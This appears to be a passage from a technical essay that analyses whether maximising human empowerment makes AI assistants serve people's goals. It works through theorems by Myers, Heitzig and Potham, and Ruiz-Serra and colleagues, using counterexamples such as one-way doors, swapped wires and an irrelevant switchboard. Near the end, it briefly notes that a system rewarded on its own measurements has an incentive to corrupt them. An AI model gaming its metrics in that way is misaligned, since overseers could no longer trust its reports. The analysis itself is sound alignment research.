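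*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives some experimental support for this idea. It tests attainable utility preservation, a method that rewards an AI agent for its assigned task and penalises it for changing its own ability to achieve a set of other goals. In small grid worlds, the method produced cautious and effective behaviour even when those other goals were randomly generated. For example, a factory robot that spills paint obstructs every goal that requires a clean floor, so protecting a few arbitrary goals can also protect the one its designers had in mind. But the method preserves the agent's abilities, not those of a person it assists. It also relies on real and random goals needing some of the same things, which isn't the case for Russian roulette.

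A theoretical defence of empowerment has to define the worst case. The simplest definition scores each menu by the goal it serves worst, and it gives no support to empowerment. If the person might want any one of five outcomes, a menu with four of them and a menu with only one both have a worst-case reward of 0, because the person might want an outcome that is missing.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more useful result. They study an agent that practises in an environment before it receives a reward. The agent learns skills, which are fixed ways of behaving. Each skill produces a distribution over states, which is the share of time the agent spends in each state, with later times counting for less. The learning method chooses the skills, and how often to use each, to maximise the mutual information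 between skill and state. From a given starting point, this maximum is a form of empowerment, with skills in place of single actions.

Averaging the skills' distributions gives a starting distribution ρ. An adversary then chooses a reward, and the agent moves from ρ to a new distribution ρ*. Its total loss is

regret + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ).

Regret is the reward lost compared with the best distribution the agent could achieve. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ ρ*(s) ln(ρ*(s)/ρ(s)), which measures how far the agent has moved from its starting distribution and is the penalty for adapting. By the theorem, the average over the most informative skills is the starting distribution with the smallest worst-case loss. That loss equals the maximum mutual information.

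In the proof, the agent's best response to a given reward function r is to multiply the starting probability ρ(s) of each state by e^r(s) and rescale the results to add up to 1. To find the most damaging reward, the adversary picks an achievable distribution ρ⁺ and sets r(s) = ln(ρ⁺(s)/ρ(s)), which makes the agent's loss equal to KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ). The agent should therefore start from the distribution whose largest divergence from any achievable distribution is as small as possible. A classical theorem of information theory shows that maximising mutual information finds this distribution.

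Suppose the agent can reach any of five states and stay there, and each goal can be satisfied in only one state. If the goal is state *s*, the loss is ln(1/ρ(s)), where ρ(s) is the probability that the starting distribution gives to *s*. A uniform start has a loss of ln 5, or 1.61, for every goal. A start matched to the real frequencies of the goals, with 60% on state 1 and 10% on each of the others, has a loss of 0.51 if the goal is state 1 and 2.30 otherwise. Its average loss over the real goals is 1.23, which is lower than the uniform start's, but its worst-case loss is higher. A designer who wants to limit the worst-case loss can therefore prefer the uniform start without believing that all five goals are equally common.

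Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem assumes the agent can directly adjust how much time it spends in each state, which they call a somewhat unrealistic model of learning. Real agents adjust their actions or the parameters of a program, and must learn how this affects the states they visit. The theorem also concerns the average distribution, and the individual skills may be a poor set to choose from. Except in special cases, the method learns at most as many distinct skills as there are states, while the number of behaviours that are best for some reward can grow exponentially. With ten states and four actions, that means at most ten skills, compared with up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) such behaviours. In one of their examples with three states, the method learns only two skills.

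A more basic problem for an assistant is that the worst-case loss in the theorem equals the maximum mutual information, so it is larger where empowerment is higher. A person who can reach only one room has a loss of zero, because regret compares their reward only with what they could have reached. If they can reach eight rooms, the loss is ln 8, or 2.08. The theorem therefore describes how an agent should prepare in an environment whose options are fixed, and gives an assistant no reason to unlock another door. It also does not determine λ. It adds regret and adaptation cost one to one, and if the adaptation cost were multiplied by *c*, the worst-case loss would be *c* times the mutual information.

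The theorem also has the problem with the map. Its adversary can choose any reward, including one that is very high in one square metre of corridor and very low in the next. If the agent can stand at any of the ten positions, the best hedge is to spend 9/10 of its time in the corridor, the same answer that a uniform prior over positions gave at the start.

Hedging favours having more options if it guards against a mistaken prior rather than a single hostile goal. Turner and colleagues do something similar. Some reward distributions give even a dead end the most POWER, so they take any distribution and consider every version of it produced by swapping the names of the states. If state A has more options than state B, including a copy of all of B's, then A has more POWER than B in at least as many of these versions as B has more than A.

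For the five outcomes, this means keeping the frequencies of 60% and 10% but letting any outcome be the popular one. Keeping outcomes 2 to 5 open then succeeds 90% of the time in the four versions where one of them is popular, and 40% of the time in the version where outcome 1 is. Securing outcome 1 succeeds 10% of the time in those four versions and 60% in the fifth. If an assistant does not know which outcome is popular, it should keep the four open, since this does better in most versions and has the better worst case. If its records show that 60% of its users want outcome 1, it should secure that outcome, because it has no reason to guard against the other four versions.

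## Does the first proof that empowerment bounds reward hold up?

The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* maximises only effective empowerment and never weighs a person's options against their likely goal. Vivek Myers and four colleagues defended this extreme choice of λ with a theorem that high effective empowerment implies high average reward across the goals the person might have. They knew of no earlier proof linking empowerment maximisation to reward maximisation. A sound theorem of this kind would be valuable because it would apply to how people actually behave, including their mistakes.

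### What the theorem promises

For a task with many steps, Myers and colleagues compute effective empowerment at every step and add up the results:

E = Σ γ^t × I(action at step *t*; later state | everything so far).

The later state is the one the person is in after a random wait. The wait ends at each step with probability 1 − γ, where γ is again the discount rate. If γ is 0.99, the wait averages about 100 steps.

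This quantity is practical because an assistant can estimate it by watching people act, while standard empowerment requires a search over every way a person could act. Ellis and colleagues chose effective empowerment for their coding assistant for the same reason.

The theorem, numbered 3.1 in the paper, is

√E ≤ (β/e) × J, for γ close enough to 1.

J is the person's reward averaged over possible goals, and e is the constant 2.718. The theorem measures information in nats, which use natural logarithms, so one bit is 0.69 nats.

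The theorem assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means they choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). The number β describes how reliably they choose well. At β = 0 they choose at random. If one of two actions has value 1 and the other 0, they choose the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5.

The theorem also assumes a diffuse prior over goals, in which every way of sharing one unit of reward among the states is equally likely (a uniform distribution on a simplex). The proof relies on scaling these rewards by 1 − γ, so that a person's total over time lies between 0 and 1. The published formula also subtracts a constant from every reward. This must be a slip, because with two states and γ = 0.99 it would put every total between −50 and −49. Myers and colleagues add that other priors would need a correction term favouring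 the states that many goals reward.

The remaining assumptions are that the person can reach every state and that the horizon is long, which is why γ must be close to 1.

Rearranging the theorem gives a lower bound on J of (e/β) × √E. For a person with one bit of effective empowerment, the average reward must therefore be at least 0.45 at β = 5, 0.23 at β = 10 and 0.02 at β = 100. The bound gets weaker as β rises and people make fewer mistakes, even though such people get more out of their options. At β = 1 the bound is 2.26, which is impossible because the maximum reward is 1. So if the theorem is true, a person with β = 1 can never have more than 0.135 nats of effective empowerment, or about 0.2 bits.

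### From actions to goals

The proof first replaces information about the future with information about the goal. Suppose a person can move freely between two rooms. Turning left now determines where they are at the next step but has almost no effect on where they are a thousand steps later. That depends on how they usually behave, which depends on their goal. So seeing the person turn left helps predict the distant future only to the extent that the turn reveals their goal.

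The data-processing inequality makes this precise. If actions and the distant state are independent once the goal is known, then

I(actions; distant state) ≤ I(actions; goal).

Myers and colleagues write this as a chain from actions to goal to distant state. The inequality requires only that actions and distant state be independent given the goal, so this order is valid even though goals cause actions. But effective empowerment was meant to measure a person's influence on the world, and in this limit it measures how much their actions reveal about what they want.

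The independence holds only if the effect of each of the person's actions on the state eventually fades. The stated assumption is weaker, requiring only that some way of behaving, starting from the initial state, gives every state a positive probability. The earlier hallway example meets this assumption because someone who picks a door at random can end up in either room. But nobody can leave a room after entering it, so the first choice still determines where the person is a thousand steps later. By symmetry, half of people take each door, and effective empowerment approaches 0.69 nats as γ approaches 1. Its square root approaches 0.83, but the right-hand side of the theorem is at most 0.37 at β = 1 because J cannot exceed 1. The theorem is therefore false if the assumption requires nothing beyond what is stated.

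A stricter assumption, that people can always get from any state to any other, excludes the hallway but also makes the theorem nearly uninformative. In the example with two connected rooms and γ = 0.99, one step is worth about 1% of the total reward, so even someone who values the left room at 1 and the right room at 0 loses only 0.0099 by choosing wrongly once. At β = 1 they choose the left room just 50.2% of the time. Effective empowerment is then about 0.005 nats, its square root is 0.07, and the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.18. The inequality holds, but only because very little information is left, and the average reward of about 0.5 is what the person would get by wandering at random. At γ = 0.9 the inequality fails, because the left-hand side is 0.20 and the right-hand side is 0.19.

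A designer could model a more careful person by raising β. At β = 500, the person who values only the left room chooses it 99.3% of the time, but the guarantee shrinks to 0.005 × √E.

The proof also fails for people who react to what they see. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that the ordinary data-processing inequality fails for a chain from goal to actions to events when earlier events influence the actions. Suppose a lamp lights up red or green at random, a person presses a red or green button, and a door opens if the colours match. Half of people want the door open and half want it shut. Either way, they press red half the time, so the press on its own reveals nothing about their goal. But the lamp and the door together reveal it completely. A data-processing argument based on the presses would therefore give an upper limit of zero bits for the information that events carry about the goal,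 when the true amount is one bit.

Theorem 3.1 has the same problem when its proof moves from separate steps to a whole sequence of actions. Effective empowerment measures each action's information given everything so far, including the lamp's colour, so the press carries one bit about the door. Citing the chain rule, the proof replaces this with the information in the sequence of actions given only what is known at the start. Nobody knows the lamp's colour then, so the press carries no information about the door. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid the problem by using directed information, which adds up the information each action contributes about later events, given everything before it.

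### Where the reward comes in

The proof now has an upper limit on effective empowerment, the information that actions carry about the goal. The next step is to connect that information to reward, starting with a lemma about entropy. According to the lemma, when a Boltzmann-rational person chooses among *k* actions with values between 0 and 1, the entropy of their choice is at least ln *k* − (β/e)², which means that someone with a low β cannot be very predictable.

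Myers and colleagues derive this by assuming that entropy is lowest when one action is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0. That isn't always true. With four actions and β = 0.1, entropy is lower when two are worth 1 and two are worth 0. The lemma still holds, because as β increases from 0, entropy falls at a rate of β times the variance of the action values, weighted by how often the person chooses each action. Values between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so the total fall is at most β²/8, which is less than β²/e².

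Before anyone knows the goal, the entropy of the choice is at most ln *k*. Subtracting the entropy that remains when the goal is known gives

I(goal; action) ≤ (β/e)².

This limits how much one choice can reveal, but it contains no reward. To bring reward in, the proof multiplies β/e by the person's gain, the expected value of what they choose minus the expected value of a random action. It then drops the random action to reach

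I(goal; action) ≤ (β/e × expected reward)².

In April 2025 Ran Wei, who writes about human–AI collaboration, objected to multiplying the limit by the gain. The gain is at most 1, so this can only lower the limit, and a value known to be within the original limit may still exceed the lower one.

A small example confirms the objection. A person has two actions and two equally likely goals, and gets a reward of 1 if the action matches the goal and 0 otherwise. At β = 1 they choose the matching action with probability 0.731. The entropy of the action is 0.693 nats for someone who doesn't know the goal and 0.582 for someone who does, so the action reveals 0.111 nats about the goal. The lemma's limit is 0.135 nats, which is high enough. Including the gain of 0.231 lowers the limit to (0.368 × 0.231)², or 0.007. The final version has a looser limit of (0.368 × 0.731)², or 0.072, but the true value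 of 0.111 exceeds that too.

At β = 2, the same example satisfies the final version, since 0.328 nats is within the limit of 0.420. The conclusion can therefore be true for some values of β even though a step in the proof is invalid. Wei suggested that the result holds when reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and the assistant makes the goal reachable. The example meets both conditions, but the result still fails at β = 1 because the person often misses a goal they could have reached.

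The example has only two sharply defined goals, whereas the theorem assumes that reward is shared out uniformly. But the step also fails under the theorem's prior. Suppose a person picks one of eight rooms and stays there, with one unit of reward divided among the rooms as the theorem requires. At β = 1, the choice gives about 0.0067 nats of information about the goal, which exceeds the claimed limit of 0.0026.

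These calculations refute one step in the proof, a claim about what actions reveal of the goal. They do not by themselves refute the theorem, which is about effective empowerment. The one-way doors are a separate problem, and they violate the theorem's inequality.

The proof also has two smaller faults in how it treats action sequences. The first is easy to correct. For *K* choices among |A| actions, the proof uses ln(*K*|A|) as the greatest possible entropy, but the correct value is *K* ln |A|. Ten choices between two actions allow 1,024 sequences, so the greatest entropy is 6.93 nats, not 3.00. The second fault is that the entropy lemma describes a single Boltzmann-rational choice, so it applies to a sequence only if the person chooses the whole sequence that way. Myers and colleagues assume only that people choose each step that way.

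### Later versions of the result

Myers and colleagues last revised the paper in January 2025, three months before Wei's objection. The objection doesn't affect their experiments in simulated games, but later work relied on the theorem.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use effective empowerment to measure the ability of language model agents. They restate the theorem and cite the original paper for the proof of the faulty lemma, but they close one gap by assuming that the agent chooses whole sequences Boltzmann-rationally.

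Song and colleagues also define J differently, adding a bonus at each step for choosing unpredictably, equal to −(1/β) ln π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability of the chosen action. With γ = 0.99 and β = 1, an agent that picks at random among four actions forever collects bonuses that add up to about 139. The right-hand side of the inequality is then at least 51, even if the agent earns no reward, while the left-hand side cannot exceed 1.18, so the inequality holds because the agent is random. Song and colleagues conclude that effective empowerment gives a lower bound on average reward, but the bound applies to the sum of the reward and the randomness bonus.

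They treat the theorem as inspiration for a hypothesis, which they test separately. Across text games, web browsing and tool use, they found that agents with higher estimated empowerment usually performed better. An exception was a set of retail tasks in which every agent scored close to the minimum and the estimate mostly reflected how varied the agents' behaviour was. This evidence does not depend on the proof, but it concerns agents pursuing their own tasks, not people receiving help.

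Ji and colleagues, who include three of the five authors of the 2024 paper, prove a different bound by a different route. In place of single actions they use skills, and they assume that the agent picks the best skill once it learns the reward. With the normally distributed rewards described earlier, the expected reward of the best skill is at least

I(skill; later state) / 2.02.

β doesn't appear, because the agent makes no mistakes in choosing a skill. For two rooms with equal weights, where each skill takes the person to one room and keeps them there, the information is 0.69 nats. The bound guarantees an expected reward of 0.34, and the true figure is 0.80. With eight rooms it guarantees 1.03 and the true figure is 4.03. Ji and colleagues likewise found in simple experiments that the bound loosens as the number of distinct skills grows. They found it most informative when an agent has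 strong control over a few clearly different regions.

This does link information to reward, but it does not repair Theorem 3.1. It applies to a person who always selects the best available skill, under a prior that treats states alike.

### A bound for a single choice

A bound that allows for mistakes does exist for a single choice, and it holds for any prior over goals. Take a person with a particular goal *g*, and let Q(a) be the value of action *a* for that goal. If π is the Boltzmann-rational choice among *n* actions and *u* is a uniformly random choice, then

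ln(π(a)/u(a)) = β Q(a) − c,

where *c* is the same for every action. Average this expression over the actions the person chooses, then average it over random actions, and subtract the second average from the first. The constant cancels, which leaves

KL(π ‖ u) + KL(u ‖ π) = β × (expected reward − expected reward of a random action).

KL is the divergence introduced earlier, which is never negative. KL(π ‖ u) alone is therefore no larger than the right-hand side.

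The next step is to average over goals. The information I(goal; action) is the average divergence of the person's choice for each goal from their overall pattern of choices. No other reference pattern gives a smaller average divergence, so using *u* as the reference can only increase it. Hence

I(goal; action) ≤ β × (expected reward − expected reward of a random action).

In the two-action example, KL(π ‖ u) is 0.111 and KL(u ‖ π) is 0.120. Their sum, 0.231, is β times the gain, so the bound is 0.111 ≤ 0.231.

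Dividing by β turns the bound into a guaranteed gain over acting at random:

| β | Chance of choosing the matching action | Information about the goal (nats) | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.231 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.653 | 0.131 | 0.493 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 0.693 | 0.069 | 0.500 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.693 | 0.007 | 0.500 |

As β grows, the actual gain approaches its maximum of 0.5, but the guarantee falls towards zero. This is because the information is at most 0.693 nats with two goals, and the bound divides it by β.

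Effective empowerment cannot replace I(goal; action) in this bound. If each action leads reliably to its own room, the action carries 0.693 nats about the room. At β = 1, only 0.111 nats of this are about the goal, and the other 0.582 come from the person's mistakes. Substituting effective empowerment would give 0.693 ≤ 0.231, which is false. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues separate these parts in general, showing that the directed information from actions to events equals the information the events carry about the goal plus "goal-blind influence". Exploration, noise and deliberate randomising all produce goal-blind influence.

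Someone who chooses doors by tossing a coin therefore has a full bit of effective empowerment but gains nothing from having the choice. The coding assistant built by Ellis and colleagues has a related difficulty. They estimate an upper bound on effective empowerment from how hard the programmer's next piece of text is for a language model to predict. Text can be hard to predict because it settles an important design question or because it contains a typo.

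### A floor under reward is not a target

Even a correct version of Theorem 3.1 would not show that an assistant should maximise effective empowerment. The inequality would rule out high empowerment with low reward, but it would still allow high reward with no empowerment. If the assistant carries the person into the room they want, the person's reward is 1, but their effective empowerment is zero because their actions don't affect where they end up. The inequality is then 0 ≤ β/e, which is true and gives no reason to prefer unlocking the doors.

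Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the person wants the left room. Carrying them there has an expected reward of 0.99. If it unlocks both doors instead, a person with β = 10 has only about a 1% chance of taking the right door, so their effective empowerment is about 0.056 nats, far below one bit. Even if the theorem held for such an uneven prior, it would guarantee a reward of only about 0.06. The actual reward for unlocking could be nearly 1, or lower if the walk is slow. The guarantee for carrying is zero, so comparing the guarantees favours unlocking, but it doesn't show which action earns more reward. Ji and colleagues likewise say that their own bound does not rank situations by reward. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that maximising empowerment can conflict with what a person is trying to do.

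Maximising a lower bound makes more sense when the bound stays close to the true value. The one-choice bound doesn't stay close, as the table shows, and it covers only the part of the reward that comes from choosing better than at random. Suppose the assistant can furnish both rooms so that either suits the person completely, whichever they wanted at first. At β = 1, their expected reward rises from 0.731 to 1, but the information their choice gives about their goal falls from 0.111 nats to zero, because they no longer have a reason to prefer either door. An assistant that maximised this information would therefore leave the second room unfurnished.

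The bound also doesn't supply a value for λ. It guarantees a gain of 1/β for each nat of information about the goal, but setting λ to 1/β can greatly undervalue options. For the person with β = 100, the choice between the two rooms would be valued at 0.007, although being able to choose is worth 0.5 to them. An assistant that set λ this way would give options less weight for people who are better at using them.

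## Does high empowerment guarantee that people reach their goals?

A guarantee is easier to prove for someone who makes no mistakes and faces a single choice. Heitzig and Potham proved one for this case in August 2026, while comparing empowerment with a measure of power they had designed.

The simplest version of their measure, used earlier, adds up a person's attainment probabilities, which are the chances of reaching each possible goal if they pursue it, and takes the logarithm. The full version counts later success for less and raises each probability to an exponent:

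power = log₂ Σ (attainment probability of g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over a list of possible goals g and the exponent ζ (the Greek letter zeta) is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from axioms. The logarithm, for example, follows from requiring that a person's power in two unrelated situations adds up. The exponent reflects a preference for reliability. Suppose one person is certain to reach two of four goals and has no chance of reaching the others, while another person has a 50% chance of reaching any of the four. With ζ = 1 both would have 1 bit of power. With ζ = 2 the first person still has 1 bit but the second has none.

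They suggest ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. Full control over *k* outcomes gives a power of log₂ *k* bits, and if each of the *k* outcomes is equally likely whatever the person does, their power is −log₂ *k* bits. This symmetry is mathematically neat, but it isn't evidence about how much people value reliability. A designer who wants to predict success needs ζ = 1, because 2^power/N is then the person's average chance of success, provided the N goals are equally likely and delay doesn't matter.

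### A guarantee for one choice

At ζ = 1, power is at least as large as empowerment if the possible goals are exactly the N final outcomes and the person always takes the action most likely to produce the outcome they want (Heitzig and Potham, Proposition 3).

To see why, let m(s) be the highest probability of outcome *s* that any action offers, and let M be the sum of m(s) over all outcomes. Someone who wants *s* reaches it with probability m(s), so their power is log₂ M. Take m(s)/M as a reference distribution over outcomes. Any action gives *s* a probability of at most m(s), which is M times the reference probability, so the KL divergence of the action's outcome distribution from the reference is at most log₂ M. Mutual information is at most the average of these divergences, as in the earlier bound for a single choice, so it is also at most log₂ M, however often the person takes each action.

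If the goals are equally likely, average success is M/N, which gives

average success ≥ 2^E/N,

where E is empowerment in bits. With eight possible goals and 2 bits of empowerment, people succeed at least half the time.

| Situation | Empowerment | Guaranteed success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of eight rooms open, reliable doors | 2 bits | 50% | 50% |
| Two rooms, each handle opens the wrong door 10% of the time | 0.53 bits | 72% | 90% |
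| Two of three rooms open, reliable doors | 1 bit | 67% | 67% |
| Three rooms, each door leads to each wrong room 10% of the time | 0.66 bits | 53% | 80% |

The bound is exact for the two reliable doors and too low for the three unreliable ones, so it ranks the reliable doors higher, as empowerment does. If some goals are more likely than others, the same proof gives a weaker bound of 2^E times the probability of the least likely goal.

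The proof also covers several moves in a row if each complete plan counts as one action and goals concern only where the person ends up. Heitzig and Potham conjecture a similar inequality for measures that add up empowerment step by step.

The inequality also fails for people who make mistakes. Eight reliable doors give 3 bits of empowerment, so by the formula, the success rate should be 100%. A Boltzmann-rational person who values the wanted room at 1 and the others at 0 picks the right door 95% of the time at β = 5, but only 28% of the time at β = 1.

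Mistakes can also change what an assistant should do. Suppose a person tells a robot to do A or B, makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, and loses 1% of the value of success with each step of delay. In Heitzig and Potham's model, this person's discounted probability of reaching their goal is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once. It rises to 0.96 if the robot asks them to confirm the command and starts again when they don't. A second request for confirmation lowers it slightly. Empowerment gives the robot no reason to ask, because two commands that reliably produce two results already provide the maximum of 1 bit.

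A robot that maximises this empowerment measure also limits how many options it offers. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and outcomes are reliable, it offers about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. For ζ = 2, that is about six at β = 2 and 19 at β = 3. The limit depends both on the person's mistakes, which become rarer as β rises, and on the preference for reliability, which is set by ζ. With ζ = 1 and eight equally likely goals, a person with β = 1 succeeds 18% of the time with two options and 28% with all eight, so offering all eight is still better on average.

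### From success to empowerment

In November 2026 Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, proved a chain of inequalities that applies to many steps and to people who make mistakes:

attainment floor ≤ information the path reveals about the goal ≤ directed information from actions to path ≤ empowerment.

Empowerment here is the version that covers the person's whole path, not just the final state.

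Suppose a corridor has eight rooms, four open and four locked, and a person is equally likely to want any of them. If they want an open room, they enter it, and an observer learns their goal exactly. If they want a locked room, they stay in the corridor, and the observer learns only that they want one of the four locked rooms, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. Average uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 1, so the path gives the observer 2 bits of information about the goal.

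The attainment floor is a lower limit on this information that uses only the success rate. Imagine an observer who guesses that people wanted whatever they reached. If people succeed with average probability *c*, this observer is right at least that often. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the uncertainty that can remain for an observer with a known error rate. For *c* above 1/N, the resulting floor is

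log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1),

where h(c) is the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability *c*. In the corridor *c* is 1/2 and the floor is 0.60 bits. It is far below the true figure of 2 bits because it allows for the worst case, in which the observer can't tell successes from failures. The method of guessing also requires that no path satisfy two goals. Where a person could pass through several wanted places, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count only the first.

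The next inequality holds because a goal can affect events only through what the person does. In the corridor, the person follows a fixed rule for each goal, so the directed information from their actions is also 2 bits. If the person made mistakes, the directed information would also include influence that doesn't depend on the goal.

Directed information cannot exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over a set of behaviour patterns that includes the person's actual behaviour. The person can end up in any of four rooms or in the corridor, so their empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

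For the corridor, the chain is therefore 0.60 ≤ 2 ≤ 2 ≤ 2.32. The chain shows that success requires empowerment. With eight equally likely goals, people with only 0.60 bits of empowerment can't succeed more than about half the time, and people who always succeed must have at least 3 bits. So an assistant that removes enough of a person's empowerment will make them fail more often. The chain doesn't show that adding empowerment makes people succeed, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed two examples in which it doesn't.

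### Switches nobody wants and swapped wires

In the first example, a person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms, one of which they want, and a board with seven switches. A robot can either make the doors work and freeze the switches, or make the switches work and lock the doors. The person has three moves. If the switches work, at each move they can flip any one of the seven or wait. That allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 paths, or 9 bits. If the doors work, they can enter one of the four rooms at the first, second or third move, or stay in the hall throughout. That allows 13 paths, or 3.70 bits.

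A robot that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switches, and nobody reaches their room, although everybody would have if it had chosen the doors. If reaching the wanted room is worth 1, the mixed objective also gives the switches a higher score whenever λ is above 0.19.

Counting final states instead of paths doesn't help either. After three moves, the board can be in any of 64 configurations (6 bits), while working doors lead to only five final positions (2.32 bits). Adding more switches and moves can make the gap arbitrarily large. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues think real environments resemble the switchboard, since people care whether a room is clean but not where each particle of dust lies.

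*Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case for artificial agents. An agent can learn many skills that follow different routes to the same end point. These skills get the highest possible score on a measure that counts routes, but they give the agent no control over where it ends up.

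In the second example of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person wants one of two outcomes, A or B, and presses the matching button. The interface delivers that outcome 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both buttons. The path reveals 0.9 bits about the goal, because 90% of paths identify it completely. Suppose someone swaps the wires, so that pressing A delivers B and pressing B delivers A. An observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, and the person's empowerment stays the same. But their success rate falls from 90% to zero, and the attainment floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

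The same thing happens with any number of goals if the new wiring moves every one of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit Reddy, Levine and Dragan with an earlier version of this point, that shuffling the keys of an assistive interface does not change the information between a user's commands and the next state. Reddy and colleagues' solution assumed that people give less consistent commands through an interface they find unintuitive. The attainment floor detects the swap without that assumption, because it depends on whether people reached their goals.

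### When the guarantee applies

Each example breaks an assumption of the 2^E/N bound, so neither contradicts it. On the switchboard, empowerment counts configurations that nobody wants. With 64 final configurations and four goals, the formula would give an impossible success rate of 64/4, or 1,600%.

The proof of Proposition 3 suggests a correction. An outcome that nobody wants contributes at most 1 to the sum M. If people can reach U such outcomes, then

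average success ≥ (2^E − U)/N.

When the doors work, the person can reach five final positions, and only the hall is unwanted, so the bound is (5 − 1)/4 = 100%. When the switches work, all 64 configurations are unwanted, so the bound is zero. Both bounds match the actual outcomes.

The swapped wires violate the assumption about the person. Proposition 3 assumes a fully rational person, meaning one who takes the action most likely to produce what they want. Such a person would know what every button does, so they would press B to get A.

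Modirshanechi and colleagues have a result that requires less. They call an agent consistent if it is at least as likely to reach a goal when pursuing that goal as when pursuing any other. When the goals are N equally likely final states and the agent is consistent, their theorem implies

average success ≥ 2^I/N,

where I is the information, in bits, that the final state carries about the goal. The proof of Proposition 3 also works here, with goals in place of actions. Fano's inequality adds an upper limit. With eight goals and 2 bits of information, average success must lie between 50% and about 86%.

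This bound holds even when people sometimes make mistakes. Someone with β = 1 who chooses between two rooms reveals 0.16 bits about their goal. That guarantees a success rate of at least 56%, and they actually succeed 73% of the time. With the swapped wires, people get A more often when they want B, so they are not consistent and the bound doesn't apply.

Empowerment therefore guarantees success only if the outcomes it counts are the ones people might want and people know how to bring them about. A designer who can list those outcomes and model how people pursue them can directly calculate how likely people are to achieve them, as Heitzig and Potham's robot does, and no longer needs empowerment as a substitute. The result still depends on the list, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can distort their measure if it divides some goals into many more variations than others.

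For a system already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using records of past interactions to estimate how often people achieve the goal they pursued and how often an interaction would satisfy a goal chosen at random from the list (the chance rate). Someone has to label each interaction with the goal the person was pursuing. If people succeed 90% of the time and the chance rate is 25%, the outcomes reveal at least 1.37 bits about what people wanted. If the chance rate is 85%, the same success rate gives a lower bound of only 0.02 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend these figures for monitoring, not for training, because rewarding a system for its own measurements gives it an incentive to corrupt them.

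### How closely the measures agree

When no list of goals or model of behaviour is available, empowerment may still be useful if it usually rises and falls with attainment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested this in 1,000 random environments where neither the switchboard problem nor the wiring problem could arise. Each environment had 50 situations, and in each situation a person had eight actions and wanted one of five outcomes. For every action, the researchers drew the probabilities of the five outcomes at random, with every set of probabilities equally likely. The person always took the action most likely to produce the outcome they wanted.

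The chain of inequalities held in all 50,000 situations. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, outcomes carried 0.497 bits of information about the goal, and the attainment floor was 0.274 bits. Power, with ζ = 1, averaged 1.228 bits. In a situation with these average values, the person succeeds about 47% of the time. The 2^E/N bound guarantees at least 30%, and someone who ignored their goal would succeed 20% of the time.

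Within an environment, empowerment and the attainment floor put two situations in the same order about 79% of the time (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.58). Since the floor rises whenever power does, the situation with higher empowerment also had the higher success rate about 79% of the time. The measures agreed less often on which of the 50 situations was best. The same situation ranked highest on empowerment and revealed information in 57.8% of environments, and on revealed information and the floor in 41.8%. Many of these disagreements were small, and the situation with the highest floor ranked, on average, at the 96th percentile for revealed information.

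Agreement also fell in larger environments. With eight outcomes and 12 actions, the correlation between revealed information and the floor fell from 0.62 to 0.56. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress that their design favours agreement, because every outcome is a possible goal and every action does what the person expects. A designer who uses empowerment to choose between two situations should therefore expect to choose wrongly about a fifth of the time under conditions like these, and more often when some outcomes are irrelevant.

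### Reward after adaptation

So far, each person has wanted exactly one outcome. The bound from Ji and colleagues mentioned earlier covers rewards that vary over all states, under their prior of normally distributed rewards. It applies to an agent that learns the reward and then picks the best of its skills. If I is the information, in nats, between skill and later state, the bound in full is

expected reward ≥ I/(c√(2π)).

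The constant *c* is the largest value of ln(1 + x)/√x, about 0.80, which gives the denominator of 2.02. The prior is uninformed, meaning that no state is better than another on average. An agent that picked a skill before learning the reward would expect to earn zero, so the bound measures what the agent gains by adapting to the reward.

The proof has two steps. Each skill *z* produces a distribution p_z(s) over later states, and averaging these over the skills gives p(s). The distance of a skill from the average is

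d_z = √(Σ (p_z(s) − p(s))²/b(s)),

where b(s) is again the weight of state *s* in the reference distribution.

The first step is to compare skill *z* with a randomly chosen skill. Both have an expected reward of zero, and the difference between their rewards is normally distributed with standard deviation d_z. An agent that knows the reward and takes the better of the two therefore earns d_z/√(2π) on average. The best skill in the set must earn at least as much.

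The second step relates these distances to the information I. Ji and colleagues bound the KL divergence by a function of the chi-squared divergence, which sums squared differences between two distributions. They then use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that I is at most *c* times the root mean square of the distances d_z. Combining the two steps gives the theorem.

In the earlier eight-room example, the bound was 1.03 and the true value was 4.03. There, d_z is √7, or 2.65, and the first step alone guarantees only 1.06. Almost all of the loss therefore comes from that step, which assumes the agent can choose between only two options when it has eight. This is why the bound gets looser as the number of skills grows.

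The agent that adapts has the skills and learns the reward, so in assistance it must be the person. The assistant can change which skills are available, but the theorem does not account for anything the assistant learns about the person's goal. The person must also know how each skill would turn out and always pick the best one, which is as demanding as the full rationality in Proposition 3.

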